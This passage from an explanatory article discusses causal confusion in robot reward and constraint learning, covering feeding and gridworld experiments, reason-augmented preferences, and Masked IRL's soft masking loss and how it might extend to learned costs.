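Hiding a cause did the most visible damage. In one feeding test, the reward network received information about the spoon, the robot and the patient, but not the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts. In the same comparison, a reward learned with all the causes visible led to success in 97 per cent of attempts. The table gives 60 per cent, so the results depend heavily on the details of training. A policy trained on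 the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without observing the food, so only the reward learner needed that information. The feeding network also put more weight on a joint angle and two motor commands that have nothing to do with the true reward, much as the courtyard robot that cannot sense water puts the whole cost on shadow.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the error

All three rewards passed a test on held-out data, which normally protects against a bad model. As in the courtyard, the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so the signed distance was equally predictive in both. Optimizing a policy to maximize the reward is a much harsher test, because it searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that nobody recorded.

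Tien and colleagues found that some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5 per cent. They also used a standard measure of the distance between two reward functions, which depends on the states where the functions are compared. For feeding, a reward learned from a noisy judge was closer to the true reward than one learned from a perfect judge when compared on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited when maximizing the rewards (0.164 against 0.130).

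Two obvious repairs failed. Penalizing the policy for leaving the region the training data covered made its behaviour worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Collecting new preferences on the policy's own behaviour didn't help either. After each of 50 rounds, the researchers added comparisons with ten of the policy's latest trajectories and trained the reward and policy further, but the policy still performed poorly even though test error stayed low.

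The second result matters for constraint learning, where running the learner's own policies is supposed to correct mistakes. Tien and colleagues trained the policy only briefly in each round, so the result doesn't show that this protection is worthless. Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping learned costs positive, which limits the damage because a constraint can then only discourage a robot from visiting a state. A positive cost cannot by itself attract a spoon to the back of someone's head, although high costs everywhere else could still push it there.

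### Calm water and red cubes

Later studies deliberately introduced the misleading correlation. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks in which a learner can compare only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In three, the program carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water accompanies success. A learner that rewarded calm water would reward the program for standing still anywhere. In the other three, a misleading correlation holds in 90 per cent of training layouts. In one of these, the keys that the program must fetch are usually yellow.

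Chen and colleagues' remedy chooses each new trajectory to ask about by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. It then places the trajectory in a ranked list, so one answer can imply many others. If A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mostly because the learner settled on the wrong goal in fewer runs. The evidence is modest, because with five runs per task, only one of the six improvements was significant at the 5 per cent level. The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become equally stable. That is five times as many answers as their method needed, since it used 150 comparisons plus 150 further questions for the ranking, although Chen and colleagues describe it as ten times the data.

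More answers help when the recordings contain exceptions, such as a program that stops short of the goal while its water is calm. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) removed the exceptions. A simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. They then swapped the colours but kept the sizes the same, which is the kind of intervention needed in the courtyard.

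With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83 per cent with the original colours to 17 per cent with the swapped ones. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 17 per cent shows that the learned reward was following colour. When the network received the state of the scene as numbers instead, accuracy fell from 98 to 54 per cent. Similarly, when preferred trajectories for a pushing task had a blue background and the others a grey one, accuracy with the backgrounds swapped was 23 per cent.

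Their remedy adds a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ, and the program splits the network's description of a trajectory, φ, into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training makes the first part account for the preference and discourages the remainder from doing so. The researchers trained on four tasks together, and the larger cube was blue in two of them. With image inputs and swapped colours, accuracy on the picking task rose from 53 per cent without reasons to 96 per cent with them. So the opposite colours in the other tasks were not enough on their own, though training with reasons could make use of them. In a smaller experiment with numerical inputs and two tasks, giving reasons for only a quarter of the preferences still produced 78 per cent accuracy. Doubling the number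 of preferences barely helped the methods that lacked this split, even one that also received the reasons. All the reasons came from a program, and people may give vaguer or less honest ones.

### A curve round a laptop

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to demonstrations, which brings it closer to constraint learning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. In one example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person standing beside it. A demonstrator guides the arm in a curve round the laptop. The curve fits a demonstrator who wants to keep coffee away from the laptop, keep the mug near the person, or both.

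The demonstrator also gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot describes the scene with 19 numbers: three for the position of its gripper, nine for the gripper's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A language model reads the instruction and a description of these numbers, then marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a mask m. For this instruction, a correct mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for the other 13 numbers.

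The program then trains a reward r(s | ℓ), which depends on the state s and the instruction ℓ. For each irrelevant number j, it adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to that number alone, giving an altered state s⁽ʲ⁾, and penalizes any change in the reward:

L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

The sums run over every state in the demonstrations and all 19 numbers, and the program averages the result over demonstrations. The factor (1 − m_j) is zero for relevant numbers, so the reward can respond to those freely. Training minimizes

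L = L_IRL + λ × L_mask

where L_IRL is small when the reward makes the demonstrations likely, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Suppose the network gives the person's left–right position a weight of 0.2. The average alteration is 0.5, so the reward changes by 0.1 on average. With λ at 10, the value in the simulated experiments, this adds 1 to the loss at every step. The network can avoid that by moving the weight to the laptop, provided that the laptop explains the curve as well.

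The loss covers only half of the test for a spurious constraint, because nobody moves the person to see whether the demonstrator takes a different path. The language model's judgement of what is relevant replaces the other half.

### Soft masks, hard masks and mistakes

A simpler approach, a hard mask, would set every number marked irrelevant to zero before the network receives it. If the language model wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant, the network could never learn to avoid it. With the soft mask, the network still receives the laptop's position and can learn to use it if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

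Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared hard and soft masking in simulation. They defined 242 preferences by making each of five features, such as distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug, desirable, undesirable or irrelevant. They scored each learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two unseen trajectories higher. With perfect masks, both methods beat a baseline that used the instruction only as an extra input. With masks from the language model, hard masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while soft masking kept its advantage. Hard masking needed up to 33 per cent more demonstrations to do as well as soft masking. The researchers report gains of up to 15 per cent over earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

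The language model made more mistakes when the instructions were vague. The table covers six simple preferences. The first column gives the share of marked numbers that were relevant, and the second gives the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
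| Vague, then completed by a language model | 71% | 88% |

With clear instructions, the model marked everything relevant, and its only error was to mark some irrelevant features too. This error leaves an incidental feature unpenalized but does not hide the real one. The researchers suggest that hard masking failed because it removed numbers the network needed, but that does not fit the first row. The masks may have been worse for instructions that combined several features.

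A second language model completes vague instructions such as "Stay away" by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and inferring what the person meant. It was right 76 per cent of the time. The shortest path plays the same role as the nominal policy in constraint learning, and the comparison has the same weakness. If the laptop always stood next to the person, a detour round one would also be a detour round the other, so the comparison could not show which one the robot should avoid.

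For the test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding the arm by hand. The researchers picked the recorded trajectory that scored highest under each learned reward, then measured how far its true reward fell below the highest available. This shortfall was 59.4 per cent smaller than the baseline's with perfect masks and 44.8 per cent smaller with the language model's masks.

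These gains are useful, but they are mostly evidence about learning from little data. The researchers did not introduce a correlation and then remove it, so the baseline's errors may be closer to overfitting than to causal confusion. Their main score is also a form of held-out accuracy, a measure on which the feeding reward did well. When the choice is only among recorded trajectories, a faulty reward cannot send the arm somewhere unusual. The researchers did add noise to the irrelevant numbers and found that the masked reward changed less than the others, but this is close to what the loss trains it to do.

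A mask also can't repair every fault. It would not have helped the feeding robot, because the distance to the mouth is relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same laboratory, tested a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes irrelevant ones. On a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best), it scored 1.00 when the task required only removal, but 0.43 when the robot also had to add a missing feature. A second method, which could also add features or broaden "laptop" to "electronics", scored at least 0.91 in all seven scenarios. This second method relies on a language model's common sense, which the paper says fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

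### The same loss for a constraint

No published study appears to have applied the masking loss to a constraint function. The change to the formula is small. Following Hugessen and colleagues, a learner could keep the known reward as it is and mask only the cost c, by minimizing

L(c) = J(π_E, c) − J(π, c) + E_E[c²] + λ × L_mask(c)

As before, J is the expected total cost and π_E the demonstrators' behaviour, while π is the learner's current policy. The third term, from Hugessen and colleagues, keeps the cost low in states that demonstrators visit. The last term is the masking loss with c in place of r.

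A masking loss would depend on how the cost is scaled. Liu and colleagues describe methods that estimate the probability φ that an action is safe and define the cost as either 1 − φ or −log φ. If an irrelevant change lowers φ from 0.01 to 0.001, the first cost rises by only 0.009 but the second rises by 2.3, although the action is clearly forbidden in both cases. Much of a masking loss computed on the second scale would therefore come from differences that don't affect behaviour.

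The learner would also have to alter states from its own policy's runs, and repeat this each time the policy changed. Masked IRL alters only states from the demonstrations. That is enough if the cost is a weighted sum, because adding shade to any sunny step in the courtyard would reveal a penalty on shade. But a neural network might penalize shade only beside the wall, where no pedestrian walks, so altering only the demonstrated states could miss the penalty.

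Wrong masks would be more dangerous here than in the coffee task. The courtyard demonstrations don't determine how to divide the penalty between water and shade, so even a very small λ would move all of it to whichever feature the mask marks as relevant. If the mask wrongly marked shade as relevant and water as irrelevant, the robot would drive through sunlit puddles. A soft mask's errors can be corrected only when the demonstrations contain evidence against them, and here they contain none. A designer should therefore tell the language model to mark any feature it is unsure about as relevant, and accept some needless penalties.

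The method needs a demonstrator who can say what matters, but designers often turn to constraint learning because nobody has stated the rule. If a pedestrian does say "mind the puddle", a robot may not need the demonstrations. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) proposes using a model trained on images and text to turn such remarks and the robot's sensor readings directly into constraints, but notes that the model's output still needs calibrating before it can provide assurances about safety. Masking would be most useful in between, when a person can say that the ground matters and the light doesn't, but not how wet is too wet.
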